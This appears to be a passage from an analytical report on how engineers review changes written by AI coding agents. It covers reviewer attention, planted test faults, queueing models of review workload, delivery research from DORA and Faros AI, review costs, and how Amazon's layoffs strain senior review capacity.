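Most of the cited evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than people who review its work. For example, there is initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from checking a database migration. The finding that people who let an agent write their code understand it less well is more relevant, but it comes from a single task. A direct test would follow engineers for a year or more and compare the share of errors caught by those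 who mainly review with the share caught by those who still write much of their own code.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission to act partway through a plan that the user has to keep in mind. This difference would make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that people would fail to adapt. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new users do, which may mean they have adapted, although most of those interruptions have little to do with preventing damage.

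To counter the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do their underlying task without AI. A senior engineer could write some production code by hand and help diagnose outages, but this would not restore their attention after approving 60 prompts in a morning.

### Breaks and rotation

Studies of people at work give little support for short limits on review sessions. An airport security study compared screeners who worked for 20 minutes with others who could stop whenever they liked within an hour. Both groups detected the same share of simulated threats. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that specialists reading mammograms recalled more healthy women for further tests just after a break, and they recommend letting experts choose how long their sessions last.

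It makes more sense to limit the number of prompts in a sitting and the hours of review in a day. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and radiologists made more errors at the end of very long shifts. On the illustrative team, ten hours of review a week is well below either level, provided that engineers don't do it all in one day.

Rotation gives reviewers a change of task, but a senior engineer moved to an unfamiliar system lacks the knowledge that makes their approval valuable. It would be better for engineers to alternate between reviewing changes to a system and doing other work on it, which would also help them keep their skills.

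### Planted faults

Airports use software that projects pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback and measures their performance.

Laboratory evidence supports the idea, within limits. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a T on 250 screens, 10 per cent of which contained one. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and gave feedback on each of these, students found more of the Ts on the original screens, with hardly any more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra screens worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only when their targets closely resembled the real ones.

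*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried several remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each case.

Planting enough faults to change reviewers' expectations would take a lot of their time. Becker and colleagues added screens that raised the share containing a target from 10 to 25 per cent. To reach 25 per cent, the illustrative team would have to add 64 faulty changes a week, which would cut the time its engineers have for each review from 25 minutes to less than 20.

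Measuring attention takes far fewer planted faults. At 13 a week, the team would have 52 results after four weeks. Reviewers would find about 31 of them at a catch rate of 60 per cent and about 16 at 30 per cent, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Each engineer would see only about five, too few to judge individuals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed faults could prompt a break, a rotation or retraining, but they warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could use in performance reviews.

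The planted faults should come from the company's own past outages, since reviewers who practise spotting missing punctuation may not get better at noticing an unexpected deletion. The gate must also discard every planted change after the reviewer decides, or a mistake in a test could cause a real outage.

### Predictions and displays

People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers record their view before they see the agent's recommendation. A sign-off rule could go further by requiring the reviewer to predict what a change will create, alter and delete. Software would then compare the prediction with the computed plan and block the change if they differ. In the database example, a reviewer who had read only the line that turns on encryption would probably predict no deletions,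 and the software would block the change because the plan lists "1 to destroy".

This safeguard would still work when a reviewer's attention slipped, because software would make the comparison. But it covers only effects that software can compute in advance, and a hurried reviewer could copy the prediction from the agent's summary. The gate should therefore hide the summary until the reviewer has submitted a prediction.

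Forcing people to engage with the task has mostly failed to stop them from missing rare targets. Becker and colleagues list attempts that did not remove the effect of rarity, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at. In another experiment, people first had to pick out the item most like the target and then decide whether it was a target, but they still missed rare targets at the second step.

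Better displays address a different weakness: even an attentive reviewer may not understand what they are being asked to approve. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. Showing which files the command would change or delete would give the reviewer something to judge. But clear wording is not enough by itself. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and still approved many actions that nobody had requested.

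*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compared four approval displays, using 80 volunteers who made 12 decisions each. Two displays contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other arranged them around the combined consequences of the agent's actions. Comparing these two can separate the effect of arrangement from that of extra information. But Anthropic's testers did worst after 50 prompts, far more than the 12 decisions each volunteer made, so a display that helps in such a study would still need testing over weeks of ordinary reviews.

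## What review costs in time and money

Most remedies for fading attention make each review longer. A reviewer who predicts a change's effects and asks where an assumption came from needs more time than one who only reads the diff. That time comes from the engineers a company most wants designing systems and fixing outages. A sign-off rule also delays finished changes, including repairs, interrupts other work, encourages larger changes and uses up part of the time agents save.

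### Reviewers' hours

Utilisation is the hours of review work arriving divided by the hours of reviewer time available:

utilisation = changes × time per review ÷ available hours

If each review takes 20 minutes, the illustrative team's 240 changes a week need 80 of the 100 hours that its ten senior engineers have for review, a utilisation of 80 per cent. With 25 per cent more changes, or 300 a week, reviews would take all 100 hours. The number of changes can easily grow by that much at companies that adopt agents. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled. Pull requests tripled at the company that He and colleagues studied.

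Longer reviews have the same effect as more changes. The five spare minutes keep the queue short, and if every review took the full 25 minutes available, utilisation would also reach 100 per cent.

### How waiting grows

Changes start to wait well before utilisation reaches 100 per cent, because several may arrive together and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest queue model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, the average wait before a review begins is:

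average wait = time per review × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is utilisation as a fraction. Suppose each senior engineer has a separate queue and receives a tenth of the team's changes. At 80 per cent utilisation, *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) is 4, so a change waits as long as four reviews take, or 80 minutes. At 90 per cent it waits as long as nine reviews take, or three hours. At 100 per cent the formula divides by zero, and the queue grows without limit, because the reviewer loses time whenever the queue is empty and never has spare time to make up for it.

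These waits count only reviewing time, and each engineer reviews for ten hours a week. If those hours are spread evenly over five days, each engineer reviews for two hours a day, so with an 80-minute wait many changes will be held until the next day.

The model has one reviewer, who takes changes in order of arrival. Changes arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. The average wait would be half as long if every review took exactly 20 minutes, and longer than in the model if agents submitted their changes in large batches overnight.

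The model also leaves out how reviewers react to a long queue. The growing number of approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company suggests that they may read faster or approve changes they have barely looked at. A short queue at high utilisation may therefore mean that reviewers are catching fewer faults.

### Several reviewers sharing a queue

The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, applies when several reviewers take changes from one queue:

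average wait = *P* × time per review ÷ (*n* × (1 − *u*))

Here *n* is the number of reviewers and *P* is the probability that all of them are busy when a change arrives. To calculate *P*, let *a* = *n* × *u*, the average number of busy reviewers. Then:

*P* = *B* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

*A* is the sum of *a*ᵏ ÷ *k*! for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, and *B* is (*a*ⁿ ÷ *n*!) ÷ (1 − *u*). For ten reviewers sharing one queue at 80 per cent utilisation, *P* is 0.41 and the average wait is four minutes, compared with 80 minutes if each reviewer has a separate queue. The shared queue is faster because a change waits only when all ten reviewers are busy, and the next one to finish takes it.

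| Changes a week | Utilisation | Average wait in separate queues | Average wait in one shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 20 minutes | Less than a minute |
| 240 | 80% | 80 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 270 | 90% | 3 hours | 13 minutes |
| 285 | 95% | 6 hours 20 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 297 | 99% | 33 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 300 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Sharing a queue shortens the wait but doesn't add review hours, so the engineers can still review at most 300 changes a week. The four-minute figure also requires all ten engineers to review at the same times of day. If they all review in the morning, a change submitted after lunch waits overnight.

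A shared queue sends changes to whoever is free, who may not know the system being changed, and knowledge of a particular system is probably a senior engineer's main advantage. A reasonable compromise is for two engineers who both know a system to share its queue, which cuts the average wait at 80 per cent utilisation from 80 minutes to 36.

### Measured review times

The 20 minutes is an assumption. Research on review at companies mostly records elapsed time, including nights and meetings, rather than time spent reading. He and colleagues found that after the company set its target, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same author. The AI-labelled requests also drew about 9 per cent more human comments, but no more rounds of revision. The researchers interpret the delay as a sign that review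 capacity had not kept up with faster code writing.

A merge time can be short because nobody reviewed the change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 agent-written pull requests that public projects merged in May and June 2026. Those from OpenAI's Codex merged in a median of 11 minutes, and a person had reviewed 39 per cent of them. Those from Cursor took a median of 4.3 hours, and a person had reviewed 88 per cent.

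Reviewers also spend time on changes that never go live. AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human-written ones, according to Lines in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*. The figure comes from a report based on 8.1 million pull requests by LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams. Lines and his colleagues found no such gap at their company. If a team refused half of its agents' changes, each one it released would take two reviews, or 40 minutes.

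### Interruptions, larger changes and late repairs

If each review interrupts other work and the engineer needs ten minutes to refocus, the illustrative team loses 40 hours a week on top of the 80 it spends reviewing. Two fixed review sessions a day would cut each engineer's interruptions from 24 a week to ten, but changes would have to wait for the next session.

Waiting for review also encourages engineers to combine several edits into one submission so that they wait only once. Reviewers then have more to read at a time, and if the release causes trouble, rolling it back removes the sound edits along with the faulty one.

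Waiting does the most harm when the change is a repair. A fault that turns customers away does more damage for every hour its fix spends in the queue. A team can move repairs to the front, but other changes then wait longer, and reviewers come under pressure to approve a hurried fix quickly.

Review also reduces the benefit of using an agent. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* describes an analysis of 1,110 comments from Google software engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers often used the time they saved writing code to check it, and when a code's author worked faster, the reviewer often had more work. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a yearly survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 per cent. Checking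 may explain part of the fall, but developers may also have become better at estimating how much time they save.

A delay matters more when the agent has done a lot of work. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's changes would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours. If changes like these wait two days for approval, the company loses much of the speed it was paying for.

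### Approval from outside the team

The best-known evidence on approval and delivery comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that Google acquired in 2018. DORA surveys people who write and run software about how they work, how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes fail.

The 2018 book *Accelerate*, by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, examined approval by someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change advisory board (a committee that approves releases). It found, as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, that organisations with outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and recovered more slowly from failures. The share of changes that failed was unrelated to outside approval. The book concludes that outside approval is worse than no approval process.

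DORA tested this again in an annual report also titled *Accelerate* (2019). Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle describe it as drawing on six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals. They distinguished a clear, lightweight approval process from a formal one in which an outside body or a senior manager must approve significant changes. People whose organisation had the formal process were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the lowest delivery performance. The researchers found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, but they did find support for their hypothesis that extra approvals lead to slower, larger and riskier releases.

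One sentence in the 2019 report reads as though earlier research had linked heavy approval processes to lower failure rates. This is probably a slip, because the next paragraph and the book both contradict it.

High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a study by the UK's financial regulator of about a million changes. Advisory boards approved more than 90 per cent of major changes, and some firms rejected none in 2019, although a high approval rate by itself is weak evidence against the boards. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board was unrelated to availability or failure rates, but that effective change management was strongly correlated with better availability. This suggests that the problem is sending every change to a board, rather than change control itself.

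DORA recommends approval by a colleague on the same team, supported by automated tests. Sign-off by a senior engineer who works on the affected system fits that recommendation. A company with few senior engineers may end up having them sign off changes for several unfamiliar teams, which is closer to review by the advisory board. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. It also advises companies to make the ordinary process fast enough to use in emergencies.

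### How far the findings transfer

The DORA surveys show a correlation, but the cause could run in the other direction, because companies that have had outages are more likely to require formal approval. Approval could therefore prevent some failures even if the companies that require it have average failure rates. Some link with slow delivery is also to be expected, because an added step takes time and DORA counts speed as part of performance.

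People wrote nearly all the software changes behind the 2018 and 2019 results. They could usually explain their changes, and they could produce them only as fast as they could type and think. Agents remove that limit, so queues may now be a bigger problem. But an agent's operator may not understand the code, which makes another reader more valuable than before. The older findings are therefore a better guide to the time and money that approval takes than to its benefit.

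DORA's 2024 survey linked a 25 per cent increase in AI adoption to an estimated 1.5 per cent fall in delivery throughput and a 7.2 per cent rise in instability, which covers failed changes and the unplanned work they cause. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) linked greater adoption to higher throughput, but also to higher instability. The researchers compared people in similar circumstances with different levels of AI adoption.

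The survey measured adoption by combining how much people relied on AI, how often they turned to it first and how far they trusted its output. People who trust the output more may also check it less, so the result cannot separate the effect of using AI from that of careless checking. It is also weak evidence about agents, since 61 per cent of respondents never used AI in a mode that lets it work without direct supervision.

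DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) builds on the 2025 results and adds a calculator for estimating return on investment. It calls the time developers spend checking generated code a "verification tax." DORA suggests that faster coding overwhelms release pipelines and manual review, and expects the resulting instability to be temporary. The survey does not follow companies long enough to test that expectation.

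### Faros AI's telemetry

Articles about AI and code review often cite a 31.3 per cent rise in changes merged without any review. The figure comes from Faros AI's *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), which uses two years of records from about 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Neither a person nor an AI tool had reviewed these changes.

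The 31.3 per cent figure is a relative increase, and Faros AI does not publish the starting level. If 10 per cent of changes had previously gone unreviewed, the new share would be about 13 per cent. It is also unclear whether the figure refers to the number of unreviewed changes or their share of all changes. Merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2 per cent, so if the number of unreviewed changes rose by 31.3 per cent, their share rose by only about 13 per cent in relative terms.

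The waiting times are consistent with an overloaded review queue. The median time to a first review rose by 157 per cent, and the median time in review grew more than fivefold. Pull requests were 51 per cent larger on average, and developers handled 67 per cent more of them each day. But for most teams, the quarters with the most AI use were probably also the most recent, so other changes over those two years, including a loss of reviewers, could have contributed to the delays.

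Faros AI's incident figures are harder to accept. It reports that monthly incidents rose by 58 per cent and incidents per pull request by 243 per cent. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, but merged pull requests per developer increased. The two figures may come from different groups of teams, since not every company records every measure. Either way, the claim that the chance of an incident per merged change has more than tripled needs better support. Faros AI also does not link individual changes to later failures, so paddo's objection to the New Relic survey applies here too.

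Bugs per developer rose by 9 per cent in Faros AI's 2025 report and by 54 per cent in its 2026 report. In another retelling error, Osmani writes in *Agentic Code Review* that the defect rate per developer rose from 9 to 54 per cent, treating two separate growth figures as the start and end of one rise.

Faros AI sells software that measures engineering work, so it gains if managers worry about problems they cannot see. It argues against adding reviewers or making gates stricter, and recommends better controls on AI while it writes the code. Its data don't show which approach works better, because Faros AI did not compare teams that tightened review with teams that didn't. Agents opened fewer than 1 per cent of the pull requests by themselves, so the results mostly concern developers using AI tools.

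### A break-even calculation

Review pays for itself when the outages it prevents would have cost more than the review. For a single change, the condition is:

*h* × *c* × *q* × *L* > review cost + delay cost

As before, *h* is the harmful share and *c* is the catch rate. Without the review, tests, a staged rollout or luck would still have kept some of the caught faults from doing serious damage, so *q* is the share of caught faults that would have caused an outage. *L* is the loss from one outage.

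DORA's calculator uses a sample engineer cost of $176,000 a year, or $88 an hour for 2,000 hours, so a 20-minute review costs about $29. At that rate, the illustrative team's reviews cost about $7,000 a week, or $350,000 over a 50-week year, the equivalent of two full-time engineers. Senior engineers are likely to cost more. The calculator's sample values also include four hours to repair a failed release and $100,000 for each hour of downtime, which makes *L* $400,000.

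With these values, preventing one outage a year would more than pay for all the team's reviews. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, reviewers stop about 360 harmful changes a year, so the reviews break even if about one in 400 of those changes would have caused such an outage. At the 36 per cent catch rate from the earlier example, the break-even rate is about one in 245.

DORA calls its results high-uncertainty estimates, and the $400,000 figure cannot apply to every harmful change. At a catch rate of 60 per cent, the team still releases 4.8 harmful changes a week, which at $400,000 each would cost $96 million a year. Most harmful changes must do far less damage, or the later safeguards must contain them. However, the assumption that 5 per cent of the team's changes are harmful may be too low. It implies that about 2 per cent of the changes released after review are harmful, whereas only about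 17 per cent of respondents to DORA's 2025 survey reported a failed-change rate of 4 per cent or less. If more changes are harmful, review is more worthwhile.

The calculation so far compares review with no review. A company considering senior sign-off usually has ordinary code review already, so only the additional faults that senior engineers catch should count. If colleagues at any grade would catch 50 per cent of faults and adding a senior review raises that to 60 per cent, the added review breaks even when about one in 70 of the additional faults would have caused a $400,000 outage. If the senior review replaces the ordinary one, the company adds only the difference in pay and any extra waiting.

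Waiting for review can cost much more than the reviewer's pay. In DORA's example, a successful feature brings in $500,000 a year and a third of features succeed, so delaying a feature by a day costs about $460 on average. If every change held up a feature for a day, the cost per change would rise from $29 to about $490, and one in four of the additional faults would have to cause an outage for review to break even. Few changes hold up a whole feature, so this is close to the worst case. Even so, a company should find out how long changes wait for a senior engineer before it worries about the engineer's salary.

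Asking the same engineers to approve more changes each week pushes their utilisation towards 100 per cent. Changes then wait longer for approval, and hurried reviewers catch fewer faults. A company can reduce the load by adding reviewers or reviewing fewer changes.

Outages also vary widely in the damage they cause, which an average doesn't show. Almost all of Amazon's known lost orders in March 2026 came from one afternoon. A company could therefore pay for years of review without preventing a comparable outage, or recover the whole cost when a reviewer rejects a single change.

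## What happens when layoffs reduce the number of reviewers

When a company lays off engineers, it loses review hours, but its agents can still submit as many changes as before. Amazon has been in this position since October 2025. The total size of its job cuts is well documented, but published accounts do not show how many of the people who left could have signed off a change.

### Amazon's job cuts

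Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and about 16,000 more in January 2026. The two rounds removed almost 10 per cent of its corporate workforce, according to the German broadcaster DW. In its January message to staff, Amazon (2026) said announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan".

Amazon's later rounds of layoffs were much smaller than the first two. In July it cut an undisclosed number of jobs in the division that builds its large AI models (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*). In October it reportedly cut fewer than 1,000, mainly in the stores division, which runs the main website (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division*). Retail engineering was among the teams that lost people (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit*). Amazon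 cut about 250 more jobs in its devices business later that month, and on 1 December it confirmed another round. Reuters estimated the December cuts at fewer than 1,000 (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent*), and James (2026, *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again*) puts the stores team's share at about 300. Some of the cuts in these later rounds came in the business that had the March outages and then adopted the 90-day reset.

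The best information about who left comes from the notices of large layoffs that Amazon must file in Washington state, where it has its main headquarters. Amazon laid off 2,303 people there in the October 2025 round, including more than 600 software engineers, according to GeekWire. Software engineers were again the largest group among the 2,198 people laid off there in the January round. GeekWire reports that more than half of the January cuts were in "core product and engineering", but this category includes product and programme managers, so it doesn't show how many engineers were cut.

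Both rounds included senior and principal-level staff. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* reports that Amazon eliminated hundreds of jobs in the state across three grades of software engineer, the third being Amazon's senior grade, but does not give a number for each. The two filings also cover only about 15 per cent of the 30,000 jobs. It is therefore unknown how many senior engineers Amazon lost worldwide, or how many of them reviewed code.

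Amazon's explanations for the cuts have varied. Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, described the October round as a response to automation and AI and an effort to remove layers of management (Axios, *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally*, 2025). Days later, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, said the round was "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and blamed culture (Angelo, *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments*, 2026). If Jassy is right, the cuts are not evidence that agents had reduced the remaining engineers' workload.

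### The dispute over urgent incidents

Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that their business units faced more "Sev2s" each day because of the job cuts. A Sev2 is an incident that needs a rapid response to prevent an outage. Amazon disputed that the cuts had caused an increase in recent outages.

Both statements could be true. The engineers were talking about urgent incidents, most of which presumably never become outages. A team that takes over a disbanded team's systems also takes over their incidents, so each remaining team can have more incidents to handle even if the company's total has not changed. Neither side gave figures. A useful test would compare Sev2s per system before and after the cuts, in teams that lost people and teams that did not.

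The dates make it harder to link the layoffs to the March outages. In Washington, people laid off in January were due to leave the payroll between late April and late June, after the outages. But they may have stopped working on their systems much earlier, since Amazon offered most US employees 90 days to look for another job inside the company. The October cuts had longer to take effect, but no published account connects any March outage to a particular person's departure.

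### The illustrative team with nine reviewers, then eight

The illustrative team's ten senior engineers spend 80 of their 100 available hours a week reviewing 240 changes. If one leaves and the number of changes stays the same, utilisation rises from 80 to 89 per cent. In the simplest queue model, the average wait then doubles from four review times to eight. If a second engineer leaves, reviews take up all 80 remaining hours, and the queue grows without limit.

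| Team | Time per review | Utilisation | Average wait in separate queues | Changes without senior review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers | 20 minutes | 80% | 80 minutes | None |
| Nine reviewers | 20 minutes | 89% | 2 hours 40 minutes | None |
| Eight reviewers | 20 minutes | 100% | Grows without limit | None |
| Eight reviewers, shorter reviews | 16 minutes | 80% | 64 minutes | None |
| Eight reviewers, some changes exempt | 20 minutes | 80% | 80 minutes | 48 a week |

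Each engineer reviews for two hours a day, so a wait of 2 hours 40 minutes is more than a day's reviewing. If the engineers share one queue, losing one of them raises the average wait only from four minutes to 13. Sharing does not help if a second engineer leaves, because the remaining eight still have only 80 hours of reviewing time between them.

Layoffs did less harm to review when people wrote all the code. A company that lost a tenth of its authors and a tenth of its reviewers would have had about a tenth fewer changes to review, and reviewer utilisation would have stayed at 80 per cent. With agents, the remaining authors can keep submitting 240 changes a week, or more if managers expect the tools to make up for the people who were laid off.

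How long changes wait also depends on how a company spreads its cuts across teams. If two such teams lose one reviewer each, changes wait about twice as long in both. If one team instead loses two reviewers and the other none, the first can no longer keep up. It is therefore hard to tell from an average cut of 10 per cent how long changes wait in any particular team.

Extra incidents reduce the time available for reviews, just as layoffs do, because the engineers who review changes often also fix urgent faults. If incidents take one review hour a week from each of the ten engineers, utilisation rises to 89 per cent even if nobody leaves. If the team has also lost one engineer, the other nine have 81 hours a week for 80 hours of review work. The average wait would eventually reach about 27 hours of reviewing time, or almost three weeks at nine review hours a week per engineer.

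### Longer waits, shallower reviews or exemptions

A team of eight could keep its old standard if each engineer reviewed for 12.5 hours a week instead of 10. The team would then have 20 fewer hours a week for design, repairs and teaching. If the engineers cannot spare that time, the team must accept longer waits, spend less time on each review, or let some changes go live without senior approval.

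Longer waits are at least easy to see. If the eight engineers can review 240 changes a week and agents submit 252, the queue grows by 12 a week and reaches 156 after three months. Long before then, authors will probably ask for urgent review or use the emergency route for ordinary work.

To bring utilisation back to 80 per cent, the eight engineers would have to cut each review from 20 minutes to 16. Reading the diff would take about as long as before, so they would probably spend less time checking the computed plan or asking where an assumption came from. Managers would have trouble noticing, because a senior engineer would still have approved every change. Shorter reviews are also the easiest outcome to reach, because nobody has to decide on them.

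The team could instead keep 20-minute reviews and exempt 48 changes a week. If it picks those changes at random and nobody else checks them, they will include 2.4 harmful ones on average. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the harmful changes they still read, they would miss another 3.8. The team would then release 6.2 harmful changes a week, up from 4.8 before the layoffs.

Shortening every review would do as badly as exempting changes at random if the catch rate fell in proportion to the time, from 60 to 48 per cent. It would do better if reviewers find most faults in the first few minutes, and worse if the dangerous faults take longest to find. The experiments on code review don't show which is true, because people who took longer over the Java files found no more faults. A company that can tell which changes are safe has a stronger case for exemptions, because few of the changes it exempts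 would be harmful.

### Knowledge of how systems fail

Reviewers know different systems, which the calculation so far ignores. Suppose the team looks after five systems. Each system receives 48 changes a week and has two engineers who know it well. Reviewing those changes takes 16 of the pair's 20 hours. If one of the two leaves, the other has ten hours for 16 hours of work, so utilisation for that system rises to 160 per cent, although the team's average is only 89 per cent. Engineers who don't know the system then have to review at least 18 of its 48 changes each week.

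Much of this knowledge concerns failures. An engineer may remember that two copies of a job must never run at the same time, or that restarting one service overloads another. People often learn such things during an outage and never write them down, so a successor may find no warning in the code or documentation.

When people who know a system leave, their colleagues and AI tools depend more on the documentation they left behind. Amazon's incident with the outdated wiki shows how that reliance can go wrong. Amazon has not said whether the page's author had left, so this is not evidence that layoffs caused the incident. But layoffs make such errors harder to catch, because fewer people remain who could recognise that a page is out of date.

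In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026) objects that the mandatory peer review Amazon introduced after the Kiro incident needs the same people the company has been laying off by the thousands. Quinn describes the requirement as review of AI-generated production changes, but Amazon announced peer review for "production access", which may take much less time. Amazon also still has most of its engineers. The objection is strongest for systems with only one or two experts, where a single departure can leave nobody who is both qualified and free to review.

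A company can limit the loss by counting the people who know each system before it decides whom to lay off. It can also use the notice period for handovers, in which the departing engineer tells a successor about past failures and reviews a few changes with them. In its January message, Amazon described the 90 days as time to look for another job and did not mention handovers.

### Studies of turnover and staffing

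Research on ordinary software projects supports the concern about departures. *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software Defects* (Mockus, 2010) found that customers of a large commercial project were more likely to report defects in code affected by recent departures from the organisation. *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software* (Foucault et al., 2015) linked newcomers' activity to lower quality in five open-source projects. Hiring replacements may therefore not restore quality immediately.

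Neither study shows what a layoff does to review. People may leave a project because it is already in trouble, which would produce the same correlation even if the departures caused no defects. Volunteers who gradually stop contributing to an open-source project also differ from employees whom a company selects and gives notice. Both studies predate coding agents, which can explain unfamiliar code to a newcomer but also let a newcomer change a system before understanding it.

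Hospitals provide better evidence on staffing itself. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002) studied surgical patients in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7 per cent higher odds of dying within 30 days. The researchers adjusted for several differences between hospitals, but those with fewer nurses per patient might still be worse in other ways.

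*Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (Needleman, Buerhaus and colleagues, 2011) reduced that problem by comparing shifts within one large hospital. A patient's risk of death rose by about 2 per cent with each shift on which nursing hours fell well below the target. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) studied a law in Queensland, Australia, that set minimum staffing levels in some public hospitals. Deaths fell in the 27 hospitals where the law applied but did not change significantly in 28 comparison hospitals. Because the law changed staffing in only one group, this study comes closest to showing cause and effect.

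Nurses with more patients have less time to notice that one is getting worse, and senior engineers with more changes to review similarly have less time for each. Heavier workloads probably lead engineers to miss more problems too, but the size of the effect does not carry over from nursing. Unlike a patient, who can get worse while a nurse is busy elsewhere, a change awaiting approval does no harm until someone releases it. Tests, staged rollouts and rollbacks can also contain a fault that a reviewer misses. The comparison fits incident response better, because a failing service, like a patient, cannot wait for someone to be free.

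### The supply of future senior engineers

Future reviewers will come mainly from today's junior engineers, who take years to train. Suppose the illustrative team loses one senior engineer a year, a new graduate needs six years to reach that level, and half of the graduates stay that long. The team then has to hire two graduates a year to keep ten senior engineers. If it hires none for two years, it will be two senior engineers short about six years later, and new graduates would need another six years to replace them.

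Young software developers in the United States have had a harder time finding work. Using records from ADP, a large payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen almost 20 per cent from its late 2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers had held up. Higher interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could explain some of the fall. But they do not easily explain why young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI also did worse than their colleagues at the same companies.

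Amazon says it is still hiring junior staff. In Platformer's June 2026 interview *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*, Matt Garman said that Amazon as a whole was taking on 11,000 interns and new graduates that year. He argued that they cost the least, learn new tools willingly and have no bad habits. He had earlier called replacing junior staff with AI "one of the dumbest things I've ever heard".

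The 11,000 figure is hard to compare with the 30,000 jobs Amazon cut because it combines interns, who may never return, with permanent employees, and doesn't separate software engineers from other roles. Amazon has also cut some junior jobs. In August 2026 it laid off 49 people at one building near Seattle, including entry-level engineers and senior software managers, according to Schlosser (2026), in *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs*. Even if every new hire were an engineer, none would be ready to replace a senior reviewer for several years.

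New hires also need work that teaches them how systems behave. An Amazon engineer early in their career told the Guardian that they had written detailed procedures for AI to follow, and worried that handing work to AI was slowing their own learning (Bansal, 2026, *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything*). In the experiment described earlier, people who let an agent write their code understood it less well. A sign-off rule could help, because junior engineers learn a lot when a senior engineer explains why they rejected a change. But explanations take time, and they are likely to be the first thing an overloaded reviewer drops.

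### The case that fewer people can review well

AI tools could free up enough time to replace the review hours lost to layoffs. To restore the original 100 review hours, nine engineers would each need to spend about 67 more minutes a week on review, and eight would each need to spend 2.5 more hours. If agents save each senior engineer half a day of coding a week, either team could easily make up the hours, as long as the engineers spend the saved time on review.

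Garman says that Amazon's developers are more productive than ever and that most no longer write code by hand. The most AI-focused teams spend more time thinking about the product, but also more time "babysitting deployments", because the release systems haven't caught up. Part of the time they save goes into getting changes safely into production. Garman expects better automation to remove that work, which would strengthen the case for smaller teams.

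The engineers in Bansal's article are less positive. One in the retail business described a colleague who said an agent had saved a week of work on a feature. In the code review, other engineers had left dozens of comments pointing out basic problems, so they had taken on some of the work the colleague saved. Another developer, whose job had become mostly correcting code from Kiro, lost that job a few days after speaking to the newspaper. The article draws on little more than half a dozen current and former employees. Amazon replied that the vast majority of its teams get a lot of value from AI tools, but did not give figures for the time saved.

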